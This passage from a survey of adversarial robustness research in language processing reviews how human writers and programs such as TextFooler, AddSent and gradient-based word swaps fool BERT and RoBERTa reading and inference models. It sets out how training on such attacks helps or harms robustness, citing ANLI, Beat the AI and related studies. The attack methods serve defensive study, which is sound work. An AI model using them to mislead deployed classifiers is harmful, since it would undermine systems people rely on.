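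Tramèr and colleagues also ran a better-controlled experiment, in which they trained a series of models with projected gradient descent and varied only how much the pixels could change. The larger the bound, the less often the model agreed with people on the altered images. Even models trained with bounds below 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, did worse than an undefended model. A model trained with a bound of 0.2 also did worse than an undefended one on images altered by 0.3 or more, although its robustness would not have extended that far.

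They also tested a defence with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of test images, the model provably gives the correct original label as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.4. On 100 images that the program had altered within this limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. One of the researchers then altered 50 images by hand, and agreement with the human labels fell to 12%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the wrong label for images that no longer showed the original digit.

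The reason is a mismatch between distance and meaning. For an input $x$ with the correct label $y$, let

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\lVert\Delta\rVert : \text{people would give } x+\Delta \text{ a different label}\}$$

be the size of the smallest change that alters the right answer. A model that keeps its answer for every change up to some bound larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ must be wrong about at least one of them. If the bound is smaller, the model may still be fooled by larger changes that people would find irrelevant. No single bound avoids both problems unless changes that preserve the label are always smaller than changes that alter it. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a measure of distance with this property is as hard as solving the classification task itself, since one could then label any input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

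The argument is weaker than it looks when applied to text. Replacing a word almost always causes a shift larger than 1%, so the 2019 training never rewarded a model for keeping its answer when "domestic" was replaced with "foreign". The training's bound was also below $\varepsilon^*$, where the theory does not imply that a model must become overstable. On MNIST, the harm extended beyond the bound, which is still a reason for concern, but that result is about pixels and there is no proof that the same must happen with words.

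Tramèr and colleagues also asked why such models do well on ordinary test images. They suggest that tidy datasets contain features that predict the label without defining it. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and small changes to the image hardly affect that number. Word overlap may play the same role in SQuAD, where it usually leads to the right sentence and a model can rely on it until someone adds a distractor. Rotating and shifting the images during training made the defended MNIST models agree with people more often, but those with large bounds still did worse than an undefended model. Wang and Bansal similarly helped their model by varying the position of distractors.

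### The trade-off in text

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, studied overstability directly. Their attack searches through altered versions of a question for one that means something different but gets the same answer from the model, with even higher probability. A model that processed the altered question properly should have given that answer a lower probability. In their best comparison, a model defended against this scored 10.9 F1 points higher than a conventional one. This is evidence that training can reduce overstability, but it doesn't show whether training against oversensitivity increases it.

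Chen and colleagues measured that effect, mainly on MNLI, a large set of inference problems. They attacked each model in two ways. In the synonym attack, a program replaces any number of words with similar ones, and succeeds if the prediction changes. In the antonym attack, it replaces one word with its opposite, and succeeds if the prediction stays the same. In one problem, the premise was that employers were still driving, and BERT correctly classified "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles" as following from it. When the antonym attack changed "Employers" to "employee", BERT gave the same classification with 99.5% confidence.

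The defences were A2T, a conventional form of adversarial training on word swaps, and SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms throughout training. Chen and colleagues added a method of their own, Balanced Adversarial Training. It measures the distance $d$ between the model's internal representations of two texts, and adds to the ordinary loss

$$\alpha\, d(x, x_{\text{syn}}) + \beta \max\big(0,\; m - d(x, x_{\text{ant}})\big).$$

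The first term pulls the original text $x$ and its synonym version together. The second pushes the antonym version away until it is at least $m$ from $x$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two terms.

| Model and training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Synonym attack success (%) | Antonym attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 84.0 | 36.6 | 57.5 |
| BERT, A2T | 84.4 | 21.7 | 56.5 |
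| BERT, SAFER | 83.8 | 10.6 | 63.3 |
| BERT, balanced | 84.0 | 26.7 | 35.5 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 87.7 | 30.9 | 55.9 |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 87.0 | 19.8 | 56.8 |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2 | 10.0 | 67.2 |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.2 | 27.3 | 38.7 |

SAFER made the synonym attack much less successful, but it raised the antonym attack's success rate by 6 points for BERT and 11 for RoBERTa. Chen and colleagues also found a trade-off when models had to identify duplicate questions. Smaller training batches strengthened protection against synonym attacks and weakened protection against antonym attacks, as one would expect if the same training caused both effects.

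Making a model less oversensitive doesn't always make it more overstable. A2T reduced the success rate of the synonym attack by more than a third and left that of the antonym attack almost unchanged, although it also gave less protection against synonyms than SAFER did.

The size of SAFER's harm is also uncertain, because replacing a word with its antonym doesn't always change the right answer. In Chen and colleagues' example, "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun", changing "great" to "bad" doesn't affect whether the sentence implies that we should do something outdoors. A model that keeps its prediction is correct, but the attack still counts as a success. Chen and colleagues left out problems with a neutral label to reduce this difficulty but, unlike Tramèr and colleagues, didn't have people relabel the altered text. Some of the increase in successful attacks under SAFER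 may therefore come from predictions that a human reader would consider correct.

Balanced training did better than ordinary training on both attacks, but it lost much of SAFER's protection against synonyms, and its training antonyms came from the same dictionary as the attack's. Like training on AddSentDiverse, it shows that a model can learn to notice the kinds of difference included in its training. The result is weak evidence that the method would help with distractors or free writing.

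Chen and colleagues trained on replaced words, which are much larger changes than the small shifts of word vectors used in embedding-space training. Embedding-space training raised scores on AddSent in every experiment from 2019 to 2021 that compared a defended reading model with an undefended one. If it had made the models much more overstable, at least some of these scores would probably have fallen. The 2019 training also helped most on unanswerable questions with many rare words, and a model can only recognise an unanswerable question by noticing a mismatch. The trade-off is real for some defences, but for small shifts of word vectors it explains at most why the gains were limited.

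### Who makes the change

AddSent differs from a gradient-based attack both in using human help and in adding a sentence rather than shifting vectors. Mozes and colleagues separated these two factors by restricting people to the kind of edit that programs make. Crowdworkers and four programs attacked the same 170 film reviews.

Human attackers fooled the classifier on just under half of the reviews, while TextFooler succeeded on 99.4% and SememePSO, which chooses replacement words using a dictionary of basic units of meaning, succeeded on all of them. Researchers who worked on language processing did even worse than the crowdworkers. The human attackers' main advantage was that they needed fewer queries to the model. Their successful examples took an average of 10.9, compared with 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for SememePSO, though the human figure excludes the queries that the interface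 made to highlight important words.

The human and TextFooler edits were similar. In the phrase "one of the dullest movies", a worker replaced "dullest" with "simplest" and TextFooler replaced it with "neatest". Among successful examples that kept their sentiment, people had replaced 7.5% of the words and TextFooler 8.4%. If all the replacements were near-synonyms with a similarity of 0.8, the human edits moved the input vector by about 17% of its length and TextFooler's by about 18%, which gives no reason to expect a defence that depends on distance to treat them differently.

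Readers rated the naturalness of each review on a five-point scale. The human edits lowered the rating by 0.50 on average and TextFooler's by 0.67, a difference that was not significant. But only about 50 human examples had both fooled the model and kept their meaning, and the confidence interval was wide enough to include a moderate difference in either direction. It is fair to summarise the result as "no more natural than the best algorithms", but not to call the two kinds of example equivalent.

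The workers' success depended heavily on what they had to preserve. When they could swap words without regard to meaning or grammar, they fooled the classifier 86% of the time, slightly more often than when they wrote freely. Their success fell to about half only when they had to preserve both. Being limited to single-word swaps therefore doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Some of the 86% must have been reviews whose sentiment had also changed for human readers, so the figure overstates how easy it is to make valid examples. Mozes and colleagues ask whether research should move on to changing whole phrases, which would let an attacker reword a sentence and keep it sensible.

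The MNIST experiments suggest that a human author matters more when the rules allow more freedom. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3, altering images by hand changed the digit people saw in 26% of cases, compared with 21% for the program. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 88% and 37%. The program was fairly crude, and a better one might have closed the gap, but text shows a similar pattern. The questions that people wrote in full for SQuAD 2.0 were much harder for models than those made by AddSent's rules.

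The kind of change seems to matter more than who makes it, at least for single-word swaps. A defence that works against TextFooler would probably work against people restricted to the same edits, but Mozes and colleagues did not test this because they attacked only an undefended classifier. When people write freely, the two factors are hard to separate, because people's main advantage is thinking of kinds of change that nobody has programmed.

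### Why training on shifted vectors may still help

Regularisation is the simplest reason to expect some benefit. A model that fits fewer chance patterns in its training data should be more accurate in general, and therefore make fewer mistakes on passages with distractors, even if it has learned nothing specific about distractors.

Liu and colleagues' experiments support this explanation for ALUM, because its gain on AddSent looks like part of a general improvement. Compared with the control model trained for about as long, ALUM removed 10% of the error on AddSent. It also removed 11% on SQuAD 2.0 and between 5% and 9% on the two halves of MNLI's development set, where nobody had attacked the model. It also helped find the names of genes and diseases in biomedical papers, which are very different from the Wikipedia articles used in pre-training. On one such set, F1 rose from 84.6 to 86.9,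 although that comparison was with ordinary BERT and not with the longer-trained control.

The mechanism behind these scores is less certain than the scores themselves. Yang and colleagues attributed their larger gains on texts with many rare words to better vectors for those words, but other differences between the texts could also have produced the pattern. Regularisation can't explain all the gains, because InfoBERT and training on gradient-made text both raised AddSent scores without raising clean scores.

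Liu and colleagues also suggest a reason why training on shifted word vectors improves ordinary scores when adversarial training on images often lowers them. Natural inputs occupy only a small part of the space of all possible inputs, called the data manifold. A photograph with random noise added is usually off the manifold, while a photograph of the same object in slightly different light is still on it. Earlier work on images had linked perturbations that stay on the manifold with better performance on new data. Liu and colleagues conjecture that shifting word vectors "might inadvertently bias toward on-manifold perturbation". If so, the model would be training on something closer to the variation found in real text, and one could expect more of the benefit to carry over to text that people write.

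They didn't test the conjecture, and left the analysis to future work. Some evidence seems to count against it. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) compared several attacks on sentiment classifiers, including one that shifts word vectors along the gradient and then replaces each with the nearest real word. This attack tended to produce what they call "word salad". On short restaurant reviews, it lowered one classifier's accuracy from 96.8% to 93.0%, but the altered reviews scored only 34.6 out of 100 for word overlap with the originals. HotFlip, which uses the gradient to choose a word to replace, lowered accuracy by about as much, with an overlap score of 92.6.

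But Xu and colleagues made their shifts large enough to change the words and fool the classifier, whereas ALUM's shifts are so small that the nearest real word would almost always be the original. Such a shift stays close to natural text, but so would a shift of the same size in any other direction. Real text consists of separate points in the space of word vectors, with nothing between "domestic" and "foreign", so "moving along a manifold" needs a definition before anyone can test it. One possible test would let a word's vector move only towards the vectors of words that could sensibly replace it, then compare the results on distractors with those from unrestricted shifts of the same size.

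## People writing against a live model, 2019 to 2022

Training on shifted vectors, swapped words or machine-made distractors can help against human writing only indirectly. A more direct remedy is to pay people to attack a model and then train it on what they write. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) built the ANLI dataset this way. Models trained on perturbations but not on ANLI gained at most a few points on it, so the natural comparison is with models that were trained on ANLI.

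### How people wrote ANLI

Each round of the work had four steps.

1. *Set a task.* A writer receives a short passage and one of the three inference labels, which the writer's sentence must fit.
2. *Attack.* The writer types a sentence and sees the probability that the model gives to each label. If the model chooses the wrong one, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds.
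3. *Check.* Two other people judge the correct label of each successful example, and a third breaks ties. Nie and colleagues threw out examples on which the writer and the checkers still disagreed.
4. *Retrain.* The new examples join the training data, and the next group of writers attacks a model trained on them.

In one case, the passage described melee weapons as being for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. A writer who had to contradict it wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model classified this sentence as following from the passage.

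The first writers attacked BERT-large. Later writers faced a group of RoBERTa models, and a randomly chosen one answered each attempt so that nobody could exploit the quirks of a single model. The first two rounds used passages from Wikipedia, and the third added news, fiction, speech and how-to guides.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
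| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Average attempts per task | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Examples that fooled the model, after checking | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |

The attackers' success rate more than halved after round 1, but much of that drop may be due to the switch from BERT to RoBERTa. The comparison between rounds 2 and 3 is cleaner, because the main change to the models was that they had trained on round 2's examples. On Wikipedia passages, the success rate fell by about a seventh, from 8.1% to 6.9%.

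The test sets contain only confirmed failures. The training sets also include the attempts that didn't work, which make up most of them.

### What training on ANLI changed

Accuracy on the test sets, and on ordinary MNLI problems, was:

| Model and training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary data | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| BERT, with round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 86.3 |
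| BERT, with rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 86.3 |
| BERT, with all rounds | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 85.6 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary data | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa, with all rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

BERT scored zero on round 1's test set because the set consists of examples that fooled it. Training on a round's examples helped a great deal with that round but much less with later ones. After training on the first two rounds, BERT scored 33.4% on the third, about what guessing would give. This was a harsh test, though, because writers had produced the third set by fooling models trained on the same two rounds.

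To test whether the ANLI examples helped only by enlarging the training set, Nie and colleagues replaced about 163,000 of RoBERTa's 943,000 ordinary training examples with ANLI examples. Accuracy on the development sets rose from 48.0% to 73.3% in round 1, from 24.8% to 42.4% in round 2 and from 31.1% to 40.5% in round 3. Since the training set had not grown, the kind of example mattered. Accuracy on ordinary problems changed by no more than 0.1 points.

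But a further experiment by Nie and colleagues casts doubt on what the model had learned. They trained and tested a RoBERTa on the writers' sentences without the passages. Nobody can tell whether a sentence follows from a passage without reading the passage, yet this model scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. It must have picked up habits of wording, such as a tendency to use more negation in contradictions. The model that was also given the passages scored far higher in round 1, but only 2.6 and 1.6 points higher in rounds 2 and 3.

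Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the later test sets are hard. It could equally mean that most of the improvement in those rounds came from the same habits of wording. These habits can't belong only to particular writers, because RoBERTa scored 49.7% on problems by people whose work it had not trained on, compared with 53.7% overall.

### From human-written training data to automatic tests

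One can also ask the reverse question, whether training on human-written attacks protects against automatic ones. The closest evidence in *Adversarial NLI* comes from stress tests, in which a program alters or generates problems according to fixed rules. RoBERTa's accuracy, averaged over the two halves of a test where there are two, was:

| Stress test | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about numbers | 62.1 | 80.6 |
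| Antonyms | 79.4 | 84.0 |
| Misspellings | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| Added negation | 61.9 | 62.1 |
| Misleading word overlap | 67.1 | 66.5 |

The gain on numbers is large, which fits how often the writers used them. Numbers and quantities played a part in 38% of the round 1 problems that Nie and colleagues analysed and 32% of those from round 2. Training did not improve scores on misspellings, the test most like HotFlip's letter swaps. These scores also don't support Nie and colleagues' claim that ANLI was particularly useful for the negation and word overlap tests.

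Unlike TextFooler or a gradient-based attack, none of the stress tests searches for inputs that fool the particular model being tested. Their results suggest that training on human-written data fixes the weaknesses its writers exploited, but they don't show how well the trained model would resist an automatic search.

Repairing one narrow weakness can take very few examples. For *Teaching a Language Model to Distinguish Between Similar Details*, Achard (2024) wrote 100 contradictions that shared many words with the sentences they contradicted, such as a worker "on top of" a restaurant and a worker "in" it. After a small model was trained on these and 200 ordinary examples, its accuracy on 100 similar contradictions rose from 62% to 75%, while its accuracy on ordinary test items fell from 89.2% to 88.9%. But the same person wrote the training and test contradictions, and because every item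 in that test was a contradiction, a model that gave that label more often would have scored higher.

### Questions written against weak and strong readers

A defence would be of little use if each new model needed a fresh set of attacks. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) tested whether new models do need them, using reading comprehension. People read SQuAD passages, wrote questions and marked the answers, rewording each question until the model's answer had an F1 of 40 or less against their own. They wrote one set of questions against BiDAF, the model from the 2017 experiments, one against BERT-large and one against RoBERTa-large, all trained on SQuAD.

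The collection contains 12,000 questions written against each of three models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and cost about $27,000 in total. Writers beat BiDAF on 59% of attempts, BERT on 47% and RoBERTa on 44%. The questions that beat stronger models were also harder for people, whose F1 was 78.5 on the set written against BiDAF and 73.7 on the set written against RoBERTa.

Some of a model's failures on questions written to fool it are accidents of one training run. When Bartolo and colleagues retrained RoBERTa on the same SQuAD data from a different random start, its F1 on the questions written against the first copy rose from 5.9 to 26.7. An improvement on these questions is evidence that a defence works only if it exceeds the gain from retraining alone.

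They then trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions at a time, with these F1 scores:

| Training questions | SQuAD | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Training RoBERTa on questions that had fooled only BiDAF, a much weaker model, improved its answers to the questions it found hardest almost as much as training it on questions written against RoBERTa itself. It also lowered RoBERTa's score on ordinary questions far less. This is a much better result than Jia and Liang got in 2017, when training on AddSent barely helped against a slightly changed version of the same attack.

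The wording of the questions may explain this. The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages 3.0 words in SQuAD, 2.2 in questions written against BiDAF, and 2.0 in those written against RoBERTa. Even writing against a weak model seems to have made people copy less from the passage, and a model trained on their questions has less to gain from matching words.

BiDAF could not learn from the questions people wrote to fool it. After training on them, it scored 11.6 on new questions of the same kind, lower than it scored after training on ordinary questions. Training on human-written attacks can therefore work as a defence only if the model is able to learn from them.

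Training on SQuAD and all three adversarial sets together avoided the loss in performance on ordinary questions. RoBERTa scored 86.9 on those questions, compared with 86.3 when trained on SQuAD alone. On the questions written against RoBERTa, its F1 rose from 26.7 to 52.7. The defence removed about 35% of the error on those adversarial questions and 4% of the error on ordinary ones, so its effect was clearly specific to the attack, even by the strictest measure.

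### Sending new attackers

A model that does better on old attacks may still be fooled by the next person who attacks it. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), a sequel to *Beat the AI*, tested this directly. It also used a machine to write training questions in the style of the human attackers, because commissioning enough of them from people was too expensive.

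One model picks out phrases in a passage that could serve as answers, and another, trained on both ordinary and adversarial human questions, writes a question for each phrase. Many of these questions don't match their intended answers, so six reading models answer each one. If at least five give the intended answer, the researchers keep the question unchanged. If fewer than five do, but at least two models give the same answer, that answer replaces the intended one. The researchers discard the remaining questions.

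They trained four versions of RoBERTa-large, and randomly assigned new crowdworkers to attack them. Each worker earned $0.20 per question and another $0.50 for each one that an expert confirmed the model had got wrong. The last column gives the average success rate per worker, and the others give F1 on the earlier human-written sets:

| Training data | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | New attackers' success |
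|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| With 30,000 human adversarial questions | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| With 315,000 machine-written questions as well | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| With 1.5 million more | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 12.3% |

Which step helped more depends on the measure. The human-written questions doubled F1 on the hardest fixed set but cut the new attackers' success by only about 15%. The machine-written questions added two to five points on the fixed sets and halved the attackers' success.

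A likely reason is that the fixed sets consist of questions that SQuAD-trained models got wrong, so almost any change in training can look like an improvement, as with ANLI. New attackers tailor their questions to the model being tested, so their success rate is a fairer measure of a defence.

The success rates also have limits. No worker could ask more than 50 questions, so people had little chance to learn a model's weaknesses. The last two models scored almost equally on the fixed sets, but people fooled one 8.8% of the time and the other 12.3%. Either the live test is rather noisy or the extra questions did some harm that the fixed sets don't detect.

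The researchers also tried the models on twelve reading-comprehension datasets from other sources, collected for the 2019 MRQA competition. Adding the machine-written questions improved the scores on nine of them. The 30,000 human adversarial questions had already raised average F1 on six of the datasets from 60.9 to 64.2, but this experiment didn't test whether adding 30,000 ordinary questions would have done the same.

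### A randomised comparison with ordinary questions

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions that would fool BERT, questions that would fool another model called ELECTRA, or, as a control, ordinary questions with no model present. Each group wrote five questions for each of the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

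For each passage, they counted how many of the five adversarial questions had fooled the model, and built three training sets of equal size. One contained exactly the questions that had fooled it. Another contained the same number drawn at random from the adversarial writers' five, whether or not they had worked. The last contained the same number of ordinary questions. For the writers who attacked BERT, each set had about 11,300 questions. RoBERTa's F1 after training on each, with the scores on the twelve MRQA sets averaged here, was:

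| Training questions | Against BiDAF | Against BERT | Against RoBERTa | Average of the MRQA sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.0 | 32.1 | 23.4 | 57.5 |
| Adversarial, drawn at random | 63.4 | 43.6 | 31.6 | 55.6 |
| Adversarial, successful only | 61.9 | 42.5 | 32.2 | 51.0 |

The middle columns show scores on the sets from *Beat the AI*, an earlier project with different writers. RoBERTa scored 7 to 12 points higher on these sets when trained on adversarial questions than when trained on ordinary ones, so the protection did extend to new writers. But it depended on the model, since BERT gained less than two points from the randomly drawn questions on two of the sets and nothing on the third.

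On other data, models trained on ordinary questions usually did better, outscoring those trained on randomly drawn adversarial questions on nine of the twelve MRQA sets. The largest exception was DROP, which people had also written against a model. Training on the adversarial questions raised F1 on DROP from 38.9 to 51.2.

Kaushik and colleagues traced part of the loss to narrow coverage. Of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with only 50 of the 1,130 questions that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, and writers who noticed this stopped asking for them. A model trained on successful attacks therefore learns little about a kind of question that ordinary readers often ask.

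Models trained only on successful attacks did worse on MRQA than models trained on a random sample of the same writers' questions. The choice of test set may explain why Nie and colleagues found confirmed failures much more useful for training than unverified examples. They tested on ANLI, which consists of confirmed failures, while the MRQA sets mostly don't. Faulty answers may also have lowered the MRQA scores. If a writer marks the wrong answer, a model that gives the right one will appear to have failed, so these mistakes collect among the successful attacks. Kaushik and colleagues had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions.

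Adding 23,100 existing questions to the training data again helped, raising the MRQA average to 60.3 with the randomly drawn adversarial questions and to 61.4 with the ordinary ones. With this mix, models trained on the adversarial questions scored about one point lower on MRQA than those trained on the ordinary ones, but still 6 to 8 points higher on the sets from *Beat the AI*.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

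The writers in Kaushik and colleagues' study attacked models that never changed. If the model improves after each round, writers have to find new weaknesses, and the data might eventually cover most of the important ones. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested this idea over 20 rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To make that many rounds feasible, they had to limit the task to ten passages.

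Workers wrote sentences that either followed from a passage or didn't. One group wrote without a model, another tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and the third tried to fool a RoBERTa model that Wallace and colleagues retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences, 550 per round, and about 7,000 of them passed a check by other workers.

The researchers and five other specialists wrote the test's roughly 1,000 problems on the same passages without using a model, so the test didn't inherently favour adversarial data. Ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds. Accuracy with ordinary data then levelled off, while adversarial data kept producing gains. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the updated RoBERTa reached 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies about 79% for the latter. The model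 trained on attacks against the fixed model scored between the two. People scored 93.2%.

The sentences written against the updated model became more complex in structure over the rounds. Overall, they were longer than the ordinary ones and had a more varied vocabulary. They also contained fewer clues to their labels. A model given the sentences without the passages predicted 70% of their labels correctly, compared with 75% for the ordinary sentences.

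The advantage was smaller for a model that the writers had not attacked. Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, a later design, on the same three datasets. It scored 83.1% when trained on ordinary data, 84.6% when trained on attacks on the fixed model and 85.8% when trained on attacks on the updated one. ALBERT made about 16% fewer errors with the updated-model attacks than with ordinary data, compared with 26% fewer for RoBERTa, so some of RoBERTa's larger gain probably came from fixing weaknesses specific to RoBERTa.

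Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues argue that adversarial examples were still better value, because more ordinary data had stopped helping much. That holds for a project that can pay for many rounds, but one with a small budget would have done better with ordinary examples, at least on this task.

The gains did not spread beyond the ten passages. All three trained models scored about the same as the model they started from on a section of MNLI and on HANS, a set designed to catch models that rely on word overlap. By then, each model had trained on roughly 700 examples per passage. Wallace and colleagues expect that the same effort over many more passages would produce models that are robust in general, but collecting 700 checked attacks for every passage would cost far more than any of these projects could pay.

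## Machine-made training examples tested against human changes, 2023 to 2026

Human-written attacks are useful training data but expensive, so several groups have tried generating more of them by machine. The sequel to *Beat the AI* did this for reading comprehension, and new attackers fooled the resulting models less often. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) tried a similar idea on inference problems and hate speech. For comparison, they also trained models on the output of standard word-substitution attacks and tested those models on human-written attacks.

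They concluded that training a model on imitations of human attacks makes it more robust to later human attacks, while training it on standard automatic attacks makes it less robust. The first claim has better evidence than the second.

### One round for training, two more for testing

Sinha and colleagues' baseline was a BERT-large model trained first on ordinary inference problems from MNLI and the older SNLI, then on the 16,946 training examples from ANLI's first round, which people had written to fool a BERT-large model. The other versions were also trained on synthetic examples, most of them made from the same round. The second and third rounds stood in for future attacks, since neither the classifier nor the example generators had been exposed to them.

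The team generated the imitations with T5, a language model about as good as BERT-large at inference, so that any improvement would come from the human attacks and not from a stronger model's knowledge.

Two of the comparison methods, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, swap words. BERT-Attack queries the target model to find the words that matter most, then uses BERT to suggest replacements. A third, CT-GAN, alternately trains a text generator and a classifier, and the generator learns to write sentences that the classifier gets wrong. None of the three changes an existing input by following the gradient, so the experiment doesn't directly test training on gradient-based examples.

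### Two ways to imitate an attacker

Direct imitation treats the human attacks as examples of a writing task.

1. Give T5 a passage and a label, and train it to produce the sentence that the human attacker wrote. If $h_k$ is the $k$-th token (a word or part of one) of that sentence, $p$ the passage and $y$ the label, the training minimises $-\sum_k \log P(h_k \mid h_{<k}, p, y)$.
2. Use the trained generator to write up to 100 new sentences for each passage and label.
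3. Attach the requested label to each new sentence and train the classifier on the results.

According to one passage, the film *Dream for an Insomniac* had a very limited release in 1996. For the label "contradiction", the generator wrote that the film "was widely released in 1994". This does contradict the passage, but the method does not check whether sentences fit their labels.

The second method, imitation with controlled exploration, adds a small classifier that steers the writing towards the right label.

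1. Train T5 on the first-round attacks, both to write the attacker's sentence from the passage and to predict the label.
2. Freeze T5 and train a small classifier to predict the label from T5's internal activations.
3. Begin a new sentence. Before choosing each token, take ten gradient steps on T5's parameters so that the small classifier gives the intended label a higher probability.
4. Add the token, repeat until the sentence ends, and restore T5's original parameters before starting another.

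The gradient steps minimise

$$L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{copy}},$$

where $L_{\text{copy}}$ measures how far the new text departs from the human attacker's. Sinha and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0 for inference problems. For hate speech they used −1.5, which pushes the text away from the original and gives more varied examples.

This method therefore uses gradients to make a sentence fit its label, not to raise the error of the model that the team wants to protect, as an attack would.

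The small classifier can steer T5 only if it labels the text correctly, which is difficult when the text was written to fool a much larger model. The team avoided this problem by generating new sentences from the same examples used to train both components. As a result, the method mostly recombines phrases from those examples. For example, it combined a sentence about the population of Nassau County with another about a resort to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016."

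### Accuracy on the three rounds

The test accuracies, averaged over three training runs, were:

| Synthetic examples added to the baseline | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 32.5 | 29.4 |
| TextFooler | 24.1 | 27.9 | 30.3 |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| CT-GAN | 26.8 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| Direct imitation | 48.2 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
| Controlled exploration | 50.1 | 43.4 | 39.9 |
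| Direct imitation of ordinary problems | 22.9 | 28.1 | 29.4 |
| Controlled exploration of ordinary problems | 33.9 | 33.7 | 33.5 |

Both imitation methods improved accuracy on all three rounds. Controlled exploration removed about 11% of the baseline's error in round 1, 16% in round 2 and 15% in round 3. The abstract lists improved accuracies of 50.1%, 43.4% and 40.2%, but the last figure comes from direct imitation, so no single model achieved all three. It is unclear which method is better, because the standard error for controlled exploration on round 2 was 2.9 points.

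The model in the last row scored almost exactly at chance (about 33%) on every round, yet it beat the baseline on rounds 2 and 3. The baseline was below chance there because people had written those problems to fool similar models. Differences between scores in the high twenties and low thirties therefore mean very little. Training on word swaps lowered the score on round 2 and raised it slightly on round 3, but all of these scores were below chance.

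The gains from imitating human attacks are more convincing because they raised the model's accuracy to about six to ten points above chance on rounds it had never seen. Sinha and colleagues also added the 45,460 real examples from round 2 to the baseline's training data, and the resulting model scored 41.6% on round 2 and 38.4% on round 3. Controlled exploration did about as well on both rounds using only the first-round examples. When the team applied it to real examples from both rounds, accuracy on round 3 rose from 38.4% to 42.8%.

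The round 1 gain is less secure. The team found that longer training on the human examples was not enough to match it. But in this check, on the validation problems, direct imitation's best score was 42.2%, only 1.4 points above the baseline's 40.8%, compared with a gain of 4.1 points on the test problems. Both models also dropped to 33.3% at some stages of training, which suggests that training was unstable.

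### What the model may have learned

These models might have learned the attackers' wording habits more than how to compare a sentence with its passage. The RoBERTa that Nie and colleagues trained without the passages scored higher on rounds 2 and 3 than any model in the table. But they trained it on all three rounds, so its scores only roughly indicate how well these models could do from wording alone.

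This would help to explain an odd result. Sinha and colleagues judged 100 examples from each method and found that only 39% of those from direct imitation fitted their labels, barely more than random labelling would give. Such examples can teach a model little about what follows from a passage. But a generator that has learned that attackers often use negation in contradictions will put negation into its own examples labelled as contradictions, whether or not they contradict anything. Training on them would strengthen the link between negation and that label, which would help on later rounds if their writers also used negation this way.

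The team suggests that repeating phrases in slightly different contexts helps the model learn "the essence of the original human attacks". One could test this by training the final classifier on the generated sentences without their passages. If the gains remained, habits of wording would be the better explanation.

The training also reduced accuracy on ordinary problems:

| Model | SNLI | MNLI |
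|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 90 | 86 |
| With human attacks | 82 | 77 |
| With direct imitation as well | 74 | 69 |
| With controlled exploration as well | 75 | 66 |
| With TextFooler examples as well | 13 | 7 |

Controlled exploration raised the error on MNLI from 23% to 34%, so better performance on ordinary problems can't explain its gains of 6 to 11 points on ANLI. But those gains on adversarial problems are no larger than the 11 points it lost on ordinary ones.

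Some of this loss was probably avoidable. When Nie and colleagues trained BERT on ordinary and first-round examples together, it scored almost the same on ANLI as the baseline here but still got 86.3% on MNLI. Sinha and colleagues trained on the human attacks only after the ordinary data, so the model could forget part of what it had learned.

### Was the word-swap comparison fair?

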